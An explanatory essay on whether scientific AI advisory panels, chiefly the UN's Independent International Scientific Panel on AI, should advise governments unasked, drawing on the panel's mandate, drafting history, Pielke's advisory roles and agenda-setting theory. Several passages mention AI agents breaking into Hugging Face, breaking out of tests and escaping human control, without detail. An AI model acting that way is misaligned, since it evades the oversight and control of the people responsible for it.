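# Should a scientific AI panel advise governments without being asked?

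## The scientific panels on AI and what they are mandated to do

A scientific advisory panel is a group of experts whom governments appoint to tell them what research shows on a subject. Since 2023 governments have set up several for artificial intelligence (AI). The United Nations has the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members write for every member state. The European Union has a Scientific Panel of 60 experts, who advise the authorities that enforce the AI Act, the Union's law on AI. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, is a recurring publication with a chair, a team of writers and an advisory panel of government nominees.

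The experts on a scientific AI panel are unelected, and governments may ignore their reports, but they can still influence policy by choosing which subjects to cover. If a minister asks whether AI will displace clerical workers, the panel answers that question. A panel that picks its own subject may instead give the minister a report on AI systems that evade human control. Whether a panel should choose its own subjects or wait to be asked depends first on what its founders authorised.

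### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 by resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 members serve for three years "in their personal capacity", meaning they represent neither a government nor an employer. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff may not be members.

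The UN Secretary-General drew up the list of members after an open call. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, and he put forward 19 women and 21 men. The Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but it appointed the members by a vote of 117 to 2 in February 2026, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, as the United Nations reported. The two votes against came from Paraguay and the United States, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters.

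The panel must have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. On 3 March 2026 its members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. A UN secretariat handles logistics and gives other support when the panel asks, but it does not direct the scientific work. The panel does not need UN approval for its findings.

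The panel released its first publication, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. The report covers seven domains, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights and child safety. It warns chiefly that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Bengio had told the Assembly on 19 June that there was too little time for an exhaustive assessment and that the first annual report would follow in 2027, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Ressa added that 40 people who must agree work towards a middle position, so governments should take the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

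The report's official audience is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss AI policy. The same resolution created the Dialogue, which makes no rules. It held its first substantive session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next takes place in New York in May 2027.

Between annual reports, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes thematic briefs, which are short reports on subjects it chooses. It has issued two. The panel announced the first in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), and it dealt with a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The second appeared in November 2026, just before a summit on AI safety in Barbados, and covered how countries can build AI capacity. According to Xinhua's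 *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel found that a country can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build its own, and that the results of each approach depend on data, computing power, skills and institutions.

### The EU panel and the International AI Safety Report

The European Commission set up the EU's Scientific Panel under Article 68 of the AI Act. Its 60 experts serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months, and no country may have more than three. They chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The panel mainly advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks). The experts advise on how to classify and evaluate these models, support the national authorities that monitor the market, and may alert the AI Office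 to systemic risks. They sign a declaration of confidentiality, so some of their advice may never become public. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about models escaping control, the monitoring of models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. The Commission's notice does not identify who called the meeting, so either the panel or the AI Office may have chosen the subjects.

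The International AI Safety Report originated at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair the report. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), nominees of 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD advise the chair, and the procedures call for an effort to reach consensus but allow the report to note dissenting views. The commission fixed the subject as the safety of advanced AI, and the writers summarise the evidence without recommending any particular policy. They have taken more freedom over timing, and issued two shorter "Key Updates" in October and November 2025, before the second edition of February 2026.

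Bengio chairs this report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. When the three bodies raise the same concern, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they shared no members.

### Terms

People arguing about unrequested advice can easily confuse three questions: who chose the subject, how far the advice goes, and whether the body's founders allowed it to speak on that subject. The terms below separate them. The examples of a finding and a warning come from the November brief, as UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises it. The examples of requested advice and a recommendation are invented.

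| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The founding text that sets out what an advisory body may or must do | Resolution 79/325, for the UN panel |
| Requested advice | Advice on a question that a government or intergovernmental body has put to the advisers | The AI Office asks the EU panel how to test a model for hacking ability, and the panel answers |
| Unrequested advice | Advice on a subject that the advisers chose themselves, inside or outside their mandate | The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in |
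| Finding | A statement of what the evidence shows, with its uncertainty | AI systems perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages |
| Warning | A finding that advisers publish to draw attention to a possible harm | In some of those languages, users can get around a model's safety protections more easily |
| Recommendation | A statement that a government should take a particular action | Governments should keep a chatbot off the market until it passes a safety test in the local language |

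A warning is still a finding, because it makes a claim about the evidence that someone with better evidence can refute. A recommendation also requires a judgment about what is worth having and what is worth giving up for it, and expertise in AI gives no special standing to make that judgment. In practice, findings and recommendations can be hard to tell apart. According to Xinhua, the panel holds that a country's choice of technology should depend on the problem at hand, its means and its own priorities. This statement contains the word "should", but it names no action that a government could take or refuse, so it is not a recommendation under the definition above.

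### What paragraph 1 of the resolution allows

Paragraph 1(a) sets out the UN panel's core task, which is to issue scientific assessments of the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel is to deliver these in a yearly summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The clause describes the report as "including" thematic briefs, which the panel may issue "as it deems necessary".

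The assessments must synthesise and analyse existing research, so the panel runs no experiments. The ICC, the international business federation, had asked the negotiators for such a restriction (ICC, 2025). It limits the briefs more than the annual report, because there may be little research on a recent event. The brief on the Hugging Face break-in came out about two months after the event.

"Non-prescriptive" means that the panel may inform a policy choice but may not tell governments which to make. The term limits how far the panel's answer may go but doesn't affect who picks the subject. The panel's *Preliminary Report* paraphrases it as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which is slightly looser, because advice to researchers on what they ought to measure would be prescriptive but arguably not about policy.

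The words "as it deems necessary" let the panel choose which briefs to issue. Governments don't have to propose a subject and can't veto one. The panel's *FAQ* confirms that members may issue briefs on topics of their choosing.

Read strictly, the clause makes the briefs part of the annual report, which "includes" them. In practice, the panel publishes them separately, months before the next report is due, and the negotiators' outline of February 2025 also treated them as separate publications. But if the briefs are separate, the word "non-prescriptive" does not clearly apply to them, because it describes the report. A panel that wanted to make recommendations could try to exploit this. The current panel has shown no sign of wanting to, and describes all its work as non-prescriptive.

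Even in the annual report, the panel has considerable choice over what to cover. The Assembly ordered the report, so it is requested advice in a limited sense, but "opportunities, risks and impacts" excludes very little. Bengio told the Assembly that the whole panel had chosen the seven themes of its working groups, based on what seemed most pressing for policy. A government that wanted a chapter on AI in tax collection, for example, had no formal way to get one.

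The nearest substitute for a formal request is the panel's exchange with the Assembly. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs report on the panel's work "to hear views". At the first exchange, in June 2026, the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, encouraged delegates to bring forward their wishes and ask difficult questions. Delegates can use the exchange to suggest a subject, and the panel has to listen but doesn't have to take it up.

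The only firm limit on subjects is in the preamble, where the Assembly confines both the panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain". Many AI systems have both civilian and military users, and GPD's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary by a digital rights organisation, warned during the negotiations that the limit could exclude such systems. The resolution has no test for these cases. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network is presumably within the mandate, and the same agent used by an army is not, although the scientific evidence may be the same for both.

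### How the drafters arrived at this text

The negotiators went through an outline, a first draft and at least four revisions between February and July 2025, on the dates listed in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary from a civil society project. The outline was the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). ICC reproduced the first draft, known as the zero draft, paragraph by paragraph, and CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* summarised the first revision. The second revision, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, is available in full, as are the General Assembly's third and fourth revisions. Together, these documents show when each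 provision was added or removed.

| Provision | First appears (2025) | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning and early warnings | Elements Paper, 28 February | Gone from the zero draft, 19 March |
| Suggestions of subjects from the Dialogue to the panel | Elements Paper, 28 February | Gone from the second revision, 4 June |
| A "Plenary on AI" of governments that gives the panel input | First revision, 15 May | Gone from the second revision, 4 June |
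| Briefs as the panel "deems necessary" | Elements Paper, 28 February | Absent from the zero draft, back on 15 May, adopted |
| "Policy-relevant" | First revision, 15 May | Adopted |
| "Non-prescriptive" | Second revision, 4 June | Adopted |
| Exchange with the Assembly "to hear views" | Second revision, 4 June: once a year | Up to twice a year from 24 June, adopted |
| Non-military limit | In the text by the second revision, 4 June | Extended to the panel's own activities on 17 July, adopted |

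The removal of early warnings matters most for a panel that wants to speak unasked. The Elements Paper would have had the panel scan the horizon, looking systematically for developments still some way off, and offer "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". Three weeks later, the text no longer included either function. A government that disliked a warning could cite this to argue that the drafters had considered the function and dropped it.

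That argument is not strong. The Elements Paper came with a notice that its contents were not necessarily proposals for the wording of the resolution, and the zero draft reworded the whole mandate, so the loss may be due only to shortening. More importantly, the Assembly adopted a clause that lets the panel decide when a brief is necessary, and this covers a brief that warns of a risk. The panel's *FAQ* goes further than the resolution by describing the panel as an "early-warning system" without qualification. The panel is free to warn of risks but has no duty to watch for them, so a government could not accuse it of breaching its mandate if it missed one.

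Provisions letting others propose subjects lasted longer in the drafts. In the zero draft, an expert committee would have defined the panel's research areas, but the co-chairs of the Dialogue would have passed on relevant suggestions from participants. The first revision kept that arrangement and added the Plenary on AI, a subsidiary body of the General Assembly that would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. Both channels would have given governments a regular place to raise questions, though no right to have them answered. The second revision removed both.

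CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* noted at the time that the same revision introduced the word "non-prescriptive". The revision therefore restricted the panel's answers as well as removing governments' formal means of suggesting questions. The two changes look like a bargain, but the drafts contain no explanations and the changes may have had separate causes.

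In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance. It also wanted a larger part in nominating the panel's experts. He says the richer countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Oweke was a party to this dispute, and guidance on governance differs somewhat from a right to put scientific questions to the panel. But his account fits the drafts. GPD reported in mid-June that the bloc could not support the text at the time, and a week later the draft raised the number of exchanges with the Assembly from one a year to as many as two.

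Governments kept more influence over who sits on the panel. The second revision replaced an independent appointment committee with a list that the Secretary-General proposes and the Assembly approves, and the adopted text asks for due consideration of member states' nominees. The resolution gives the experts little direction once they are appointed. Oweke notes that it does not even settle how the panel should arrive at its rules of procedure, and calls it a vague text that governments adopted out of political expediency. The panel has the most freedom to choose its subjects in its briefs, which he says receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

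The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which member states first decided to create the panel. Governments could then ask for a way to put questions to the panel, which they now lack. Any that dislike its briefs could try to remove the words "as it deems necessary".

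## How volunteering advice differs from answering a request

When the UN panel met the General Assembly in June 2026, Uruguay asked on behalf of the G77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, whether the panel's report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". Bengio answered that the panel makes none, according to UN Transcripts. He said that recommendations would quickly politicise the panel, and that weighing preferences and values was a job for governments at the Global Dialogue. Most of the world's governments had asked for something the panel's mandate rules out, so a request for advice does not by itself entitle a panel to give it.

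### Three questions with independent answers

Advice can be a warning or a recommendation whether the panel or the government chose the subject. Neither who chose the subject nor how far the advice goes determines whether the panel's mandate covers it. Between a warning and a recommendation, there are two other kinds of advice. Advisers can present a measure as an option, without saying whether to adopt it. They can also make a conditional recommendation, such as "if you want this result, this measure serves it best".

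If AI agents break out of their tests, advisers can report how often this happens (a finding) or publicise it because the next breakout could do serious damage (a warning). They can describe how aviation authorities collect incident reports (an option), or tell governments that if they want to spot patterns early, compulsory reporting would be best (a conditional recommendation). They can also tell governments to make reporting compulsory (an unconditional recommendation). The word "best" in a conditional recommendation often hides a judgment about drawbacks, even though the recommendation looks neutral because the government supplies the aim. For example, compulsory reporting may reveal the most patterns but also burden small companies, and the advisers have to decide whether that counts against it.

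Advice that a government requests can include a recommendation. Britain's Warnock report of 1984, written by a committee the government had appointed, recommended that researchers be barred from experimenting on human embryos beyond 14 days. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, discusses the case in American Scientist (2008). The table compares it with the UN panel's first brief and three invented cases.

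| Advice | Who chose the subject | How far it goes | Does the mandate cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in | The panel | Warning, with options | Yes |
| Warnock report | The British government | Recommendation | Yes |
| Invented: the UN panel answers the G77 by proposing a technology-transfer fund | Governments | Recommendation | No, it is prescriptive |
| Invented: the UN panel issues a brief on how often military drones misidentify targets | The panel | Finding | No, it is military |
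| Invented: a national council with a legal right to choose its subjects and propose laws calls for a ban on AI toys | The council | Recommendation | Yes |

Readers sometimes take a review of options as a recommendation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on the page for its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, that it reviews approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options "rather than issuing recommendations". The UN's own news service nevertheless reported that the panel had called for safeguards to change, in a story carried by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The panel had invited this reading with its press release, which quoted one of its members, Qinghua Lu, as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

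### What a request changes

A government that requests advice also has to frame the question, which can be hard. In *The Quest for the Right Question*, Marc Saner writes that the think tank, government-funded NGO and university institute where he worked all found it hard to identify exactly what their clients needed. He imagines an official who asks what is currently known about endocrine disruptors, which are chemicals that interfere with hormones. The advisers cannot tell whether the official wants to hear about existing regulations, which countries to cover or who will read the answer. They may also hesitate to ask, for fear of looking incompetent or uncooperative. Saner recommends at least one round of discussion about the question, and a clear rule on who has the "final pen" on the question and who has it on the answer. A panel that volunteers advice decides both the question and the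 answer itself, so nobody outside the panel has to agree that the question is worth asking.

Britain's experience during the Covid-19 pandemic shows how much advice on request depends on the person asking. Officials put questions to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) stressed that SAGE's role was to advise ministers, not to tell them what to do. An internal review during the emergency, later published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), reported that people found this structured way of asking clear, though the reviewers had talked mainly to the advisers, in three group sessions.

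The Covid Inquiry concluded that the government had given SAGE too little information about its objectives, which made it harder for the scientists to put their advice in context, according to findings reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Graham Medley, who chaired a SAGE subgroup during the pandemic, told the Inquiry that ministers had never told the scientists which outcomes would count as a success, openDemocracy reported. A request therefore helps scientists frame their advice only if the government explains what it wants the answer for. A panel that picks its own subject gets no explanation, and has to guess which decisions governments are about to take.

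Someone who asks a question has a reason to read the answer. The UN panel's annual report is guaranteed a place on the programme of the Global Dialogue, but its briefs have no guaranteed audience. The panel released its first brief, in an unedited version, on 21 September 2026, while world leaders were in New York for the Assembly's High-Level Week. The timing was a sensible way to find readers for a document that no government had requested.

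Officials may not read advice even when they have asked for it. Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary at the start of the pandemic, admitted he had not read SAGE's minutes at that stage and had relied on a summary from the chief medical officer, according to the politics.co.uk article *Matt Hancock*.

Governments can also ask someone else for advice. In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Bruce Smith recalls asking the two staff directors of a congressional science committee, a Republican and a Democrat, whom they consulted most for scientific advice. Each named a favourite lobbyist, because lobbyists answer promptly, know what Congress needs and would lose their reputation if they gave false information. Two people's answers at a 2003 conference are weak evidence, but a panel that waits to be asked does compete with lobbyists who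 volunteer advice.

Someone also has to answer for the choice of subject. If a minister commissions a report on AI agents, legislators can ask her why she did not commission one on AI and wages, but if a panel chooses the subject, critics put that question to the panel. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) did so in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, two weeks after the first brief appeared. They ask why the panel took up this break-in before any other incident, and why it treated it mainly as a failure to align a model with human intentions. In their view, it was a familiar failure of secure design and corporate oversight, and liability law already gave governments grounds to act. They also complain that the panel is opaque.

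The panel justifies its choice by calling the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to losing control of AI. A request would not have prevented the complaint about framing, because a panel asked to explain the break-in could have given the same technical account. But it would have removed the question of why this case came first, or at least redirected that question to governments. Governments' formal opportunity to ask the co-chairs about this is the exchange with the Assembly.

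Volunteered advice can come earlier, because nobody has to know what to ask first. The US National Academies, writing about science advice at the UN, observe that government representatives formulate many of the problems there. These representatives may miss the scientific side of a policy problem unless someone who knows the science takes part early. At the exchange in June, the EU suggested nine subjects for briefs, and Ressa listed several that the panel had discussed, including child safety and financial markets. Neither list included loss of control over AI agents. The episode that the panel then wrote about did not end until July, so a panel confined to those subjects would have had to leave it out or cover it under cybersecurity.

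Early advice usually rests on less evidence. Bengio told the delegates that studies of AI's effects take months or years to carry out and publish, while companies deploy the technology without waiting for them. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel likewise warned when it released the report that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Freedom to choose when to advise is therefore most useful when the least research exists, which is a difficulty for a panel that is only allowed to synthesise existing research.

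Governments have little reason to request advice that would embarrass them, but a panel that chooses its own subjects can raise one that every government would prefer to avoid. Requests can also correct experts' blind spots by raising questions that a group of AI scientists might not have started with. For example, the G77 asked how countries could overcome barriers to AI that stem from intellectual property, and the EU asked how the panel handled its members' ties to AI companies.

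A government can get some of the benefits of both requested and volunteered advice by asking an open question. Poland and Latvia asked the co-chairs which risks they considered most acute or urgent. Bengio said that, in his personal opinion, the world's collective blind spot was the range of directions the technology might take. Governments had asked for the answer and were in the room to hear it, but Bengio chose the subject.

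### Pielke's four roles for scientists

Roger Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, restates a scheme from his book *The Honest Broker* (2007) that sorts scientists by how they engage with policy. Jasanoff's review repeats his example of a visitor who wants advice on where to eat. A pure scientist only describes what makes a diet healthy. A science arbiter acts like a hotel concierge and answers whatever questions the visitor has. An issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant. An honest broker provides information on all the restaurants so that the visitor can choose.

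Pielke regards all four roles as legitimate. He criticizes only a fifth, the stealth issue advocate, who pushes a policy while claiming just to report the science.

Only the science arbiter has to wait for someone to ask a question. The Swiss academies' summary on naturalsciences.ch describes the arbiter as ready to answer factual questions "that the decision-maker thinks are relevant". An honest broker can set out the choices without being asked, but only when somebody faces a decision. Pure scientists and issue advocates can speak whenever they like.

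An unrequested warning fits none of Pielke's four roles well, and he insists there are no others. The UN panel's first brief resembles arbitration because it addresses an empirical question, but the panel chose that question itself. The brief's review of what other industries do resembles honest brokering. Its central warning goes further than a pure scientist would, but it does not advocate a particular policy.

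Pielke's book includes an unrequested warning in a thought experiment that Jasanoff also describes. Fifty people are in an auditorium when someone exclaims that a tornado is approaching. Nobody minds that the speaker wasn't asked. Everyone wants to survive, so facts about the tornado's path and strength are almost enough to decide what to do. Pielke contrasts this with the same group deciding whether to permit abortion in their community, where no amount of new knowledge would bring the two sides together. He argues that problems start when scientists treat issues like abortion as if they were like the tornado.

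AI has features of both. No government wants to lose control of an AI system, so a warning about escaping agents is like the shout in the auditorium. But governments differ over how much risk they would accept for faster development. India's delegate told the co-chairs that the panel should not focus solely on risks and should give equal attention to how developing countries can benefit. A government that takes this view could see a series of accurate warnings on subjects the panel chose as stealth advocacy, even if the panel did not argue for anything in any single brief.

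Jasanoff doubts that the two kinds of issue stay separate. New knowledge keeps turning matters of taste or values into matters that facts constrain, as climate science has done with burning fuel. She also rejects Pielke's preference for widening the range of choices. The Warnock report narrowed that range, which in her view helped calm a conflict over values that might otherwise have paralysed policy. Most relevant here, she argues that collecting and organising information already involves values and so should remain open to democratic scrutiny. This applies to choosing a subject at least as much as to wording a conclusion.

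Smith finds that the categories overlap in practice. Pielke accuses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate research for governments, of stealth advocacy, and Smith asks whether it plays several of the roles at once. As a safeguard, Pielke would give arbitration and brokering to committees with a wide range of views, but Smith points out that the IPCC is such a committee. Smith concludes that an honest broker with no interests or values of its own is "a unicorn". 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* offers an alternative from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. The "thoughtful partisan" accepts that all analysis serves some group's interests, but uses it to help solve a common problem instead of closing off choices.

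These objections weaken the honest broker as an ideal more than they weaken Pielke's scheme as a vocabulary. His terms are useful for describing how far advice goes, but apart from the arbiter, they leave out who chose the subject. A panel could give a perfectly fair account of every known way to contain rogue agents and still have led ministers to spend the week on rogue agents rather than on jobs or schools. The dispute over agenda-setting is about whether that is a proper use of expertise. Agenda-setting means influence over which subjects decision-makers consider and which options they compare.

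### What a panel's silence means

A panel that is free to speak also gives governments information when it says nothing. The figures that follow are an illustration, not an estimate of the danger from AI or the skill of any panel. Suppose that 10% of new developments in AI are dangerous. A panel examines all of them, and warns about 80% of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 developments, the results are:

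| | Panel warns | Panel stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Before the panel has had a chance to speak, a minister should put the probability that a given development is dangerous at 10%. If the panel warns, the probability rises to 80 out of 125, or 64%. If it stays silent, the probability falls to 20 out of 875, or about 2%. The same calculation in the form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is:

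P(dangerous | warning) = (0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.64

Suppose instead that the panel speaks only when a government asks, and no government has asked. The panel would be silent whether or not the development was dangerous, so the minister learns nothing from its silence and the probability stays at 10%. This assumes that governments are no more likely to ask about dangerous developments than about harmless ones. If they are more likely to, the lack of a request is mildly reassuring, but that reflects the governments' judgment, not the panel's.

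A free panel's silence quickly becomes less reassuring as the panel examines fewer developments. If it examines half of them, chosen at random, and the minister doesn't know which half, silence lowers the probability only to 6.4%. If it examines one in ten, silence leaves the probability at 9.3%. The UN panel is probably closer to the one-in-ten case, because it issues briefs only occasionally and has no duty to monitor new developments. Governments would learn more from its silence if it published a list of what it had examined.

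Suppose the need for agreement among 40 members makes the panel more cautious, so that it warns about only 30% of the dangerous developments and 1% of the harmless ones. A warning then raises the probability that a development is dangerous to 77%, more than before, but silence lowers it only to about 7%. If Ressa is right that the panel's report shows the minimum level of its members' concern, governments should take its warnings seriously but not be much reassured when it leaves a subject out.

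When a panel's silence carries information, the panel can also be blamed for it. In the first version of the example, the panel says nothing about 20 dangerous developments. If one of them causes a disaster, a minister who relied on that silence can say that the experts saw no problem. A panel that only answers requests can reply that nobody asked, but this is not a complete defence. SAGE worked largely from the government's questions and was still criticised for the narrowness of its advice, according to the BBC's account of the Covid inquiry's report.

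Fear of blame could also make a panel warn more often. Suppose the panel in the example tries to miss almost nothing, and now warns about 95% of the dangerous developments and 30% of the harmless ones. It issues 365 warnings instead of 125, and only 26% are correct. Governments may then stop listening, depending on how much false alarms damage trust in the experts who raise them.

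## Agenda-setting by unelected experts and the case for waiting to be asked

Some people think governments should set a scientific panel's questions. Their argument starts from the concern that false alarms waste governments' attention, and that even an accurate warning can do so if its subject matters less than the ones it pushes aside. In their view, politicians and diplomats should decide what is worth knowing, and scientists should report what the evidence shows and keep quiet on subjects that nobody has raised with them.

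Voters did not elect the 40 members of the UN panel and cannot remove them. Their terms run until 11 February 2029, and the UN General Assembly's resolution contains no procedure for dismissing a member who proves careless or biased. A government that objects to one brief can only complain to the co-chairs or try to change the whole panel at the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.

Governments' attention is also scarce. The Global Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and has to fit in a plenary for everyone, a segment for senior government figures, the panel's report and several thematic discussions. In the Assembly's exchange with the co-chairs in June 2026, about 35 delegations spoke in under three hours, with three minutes for a country and five for a group. According to UN Transcripts, Algeria's delegate announced two questions, but the automatic cut-off ended his speaking time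 during the first, which was about where developing countries with limited resources should focus their efforts.

Choosing a subject is also a value judgment. Scientists can estimate how many people a harm affects, but no measurement can show whether a likely harm to children should get a brief before an unlikely catastrophe does. At the June exchange, Nepal wanted AI's environmental footprint to be a core priority, China wanted help for countries building AI capacity, and the United Arab Emirates asked whether the report covered people with disabilities. These delegates cared about different things, and none of them had misread the evidence. On this view, governments have a better claim than computer scientists to settle such differences.

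Finally, officials who ask for advice usually have a decision to make, so they may be more likely to use the answer. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, argues in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that complete isolation from governments can make scientific findings irrelevant to policy. He bases this on the experience of the climate and biodiversity panels and doesn't measure how often governments use requested and unrequested advice.

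### Power over what gets discussed

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz gave the classic account of this kind of influence in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They were answering colleagues, notably Robert Dahl, who studied power by looking at who won open disagreements over decisions. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method misses disputes that never reach a decision. People also have power if they can confine public debate to issues that do not threaten them.

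"Two Faces of Power" gives the example of a professor who privately resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting, but then says nothing. He may fear looking disloyal, or suspect that no one will support him. Someone who studied only the decisions made at the meeting would see no conflict and conclude that nobody had exercised power.

A panel that fills much of a short meeting with one subject can keep others, such as clerical jobs, off the programme without arguing against them, because there is no time left. But the comparison is imperfect, since Bachrach and Baratz were mainly concerned with people who protect existing arrangements by suppressing challenges, whereas a panel that volunteers a warning is adding a subject. The UN panel also does not control the Dialogue's programme. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, who identify the main topics and can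 leave out a brief from the panel.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives another reason to doubt that experts control what governments discuss. Kingdon distinguished the agenda, the subjects receiving officials' serious attention, from the alternatives, the options they seriously consider. In 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s, he found that elected politicians and their senior appointees did most to set the agenda, with the president having the most influence. Academics, career officials and political staff had more influence over the alternatives.

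The UN panel has advantages that Kingdon's academics lacked, including an official title and a guaranteed annual hearing, but its first brief still fits his account fairly well. He described how a crisis, which he called a focusing event, can draw officials' attention to a problem. The panel published its brief after the break-in at Hugging Face, adding to the attention the event had already attracted.

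In *What Is the Problem with Experts?* (2001), the philosopher Stephen Turner asks the more basic question of whether expert authority is compatible with liberal democracy. Democratic discussion supposes that citizens are roughly equal participants, but an expert knows things that others must take on trust. A liberal state is also supposed to be neutral between opinions, but it favours some when it gives certain experts official standing. Governments did this when they appointed the UN panel, whose members' view of what is urgent now outranks that of equally qualified researchers who applied and were turned down.

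Turner argues that experts' authority depends on an audience that accepts it and can withdraw its acceptance. He does not conclude that democracies should manage without experts. Governments could ignore a panel that keeps choosing trivial subjects. This is a real but crude check, because they would also miss the panel's good advice.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues in *Politics and Expertise* (2021) that scientists and their funders determine which evidence exists by choosing what to study, long before a minister needs an answer. The UN panel is limited to synthesising existing research, so it would depend on those choices even if governments wrote all its questions. Pamuk proposes public scrutiny through a court in which experts argue opposing sides of a scientific dispute before a jury of citizens. Letting ministers write the panel's questions in private would leave most of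 her concern unaddressed.

### The agenda-setter model

Kingdon's distinction between subjects and options matters because control over options can give much more power. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Referenda, and the Status Quo* (1978), which considers officials who want a large budget and alone can propose one. Voters can accept the proposal or fall back on a default budget, but cannot propose their own.

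The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that policies are rated from 0 to 10 for strictness and current policy is at 2. The median government, when governments are ranked by how strict they want policy to be, wants 5. The panel wants 9. Each government prefers whichever policy is closer to its ideal, and a majority decides.

If the panel only raises the subject, any government may propose any policy. A proposal of 5, the median government's preference, then beats every alternative. The median government votes for 5 each time, joined by the governments that want less strictness when the alternative is stricter and by those that want more when it is looser. The median government therefore gets the policy it wants, even though the panel started the discussion.

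Now suppose the panel can confine governments to a single proposal, *x*, against current policy. The median government is 3 points from its ideal under current policy, so it accepts any proposal less than 3 points away:

|*x* − 5| < |2 − 5|, which means 2 < *x* < 8

The panel wants 9 but can't get it, so it proposes something just below 8, such as 7.9. Every government whose ideal is above 4.95, the midpoint between 2 and 7.9, votes in favour. That includes the median government and all the stricter ones, which together form a majority.

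| What the panel can do | Resulting policy | Distance from the median government's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent, while nobody else raises the subject | 2 | 3 |
| Raise the subject and leave the options open | 5 | 0 |
| Confine governments to one proposal against current policy | Almost 8 | Almost 3 |

The median government gains most when the panel raises the subject but leaves the options open. If the panel can also restrict the options, the median government ends up barely better off than if nobody had raised the subject. The larger danger is therefore that a panel will narrow the options, which it can do just as well when answering a request. With these numbers, making the panel wait for requests would risk leaving policy at 2 and would still let the panel push for almost 8 once asked.

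The panel's power also depends on how far current policy is from the median government's ideal. The highest policy that government will tolerate is twice its ideal minus the current policy. If current policy were at 4, the panel could get almost 6. If it were at 0, the panel could get its full 9, because the median government would prefer nearly anything to no rules. A panel therefore has the most influence over policy on new problems, for which governments have few existing rules.

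Advisers can narrow a government's choice even when they offer a long list of options. Suppose the panel presents policies at 0.5, 1 and 7.9. The median government still picks 7.9, because the other two are further from its ideal than current policy is. The list therefore has the same effect as proposing 7.9 alone. To judge whether advisers have narrowed the choice, governments should check whether a moderate option is missing rather than rely on the number of options.

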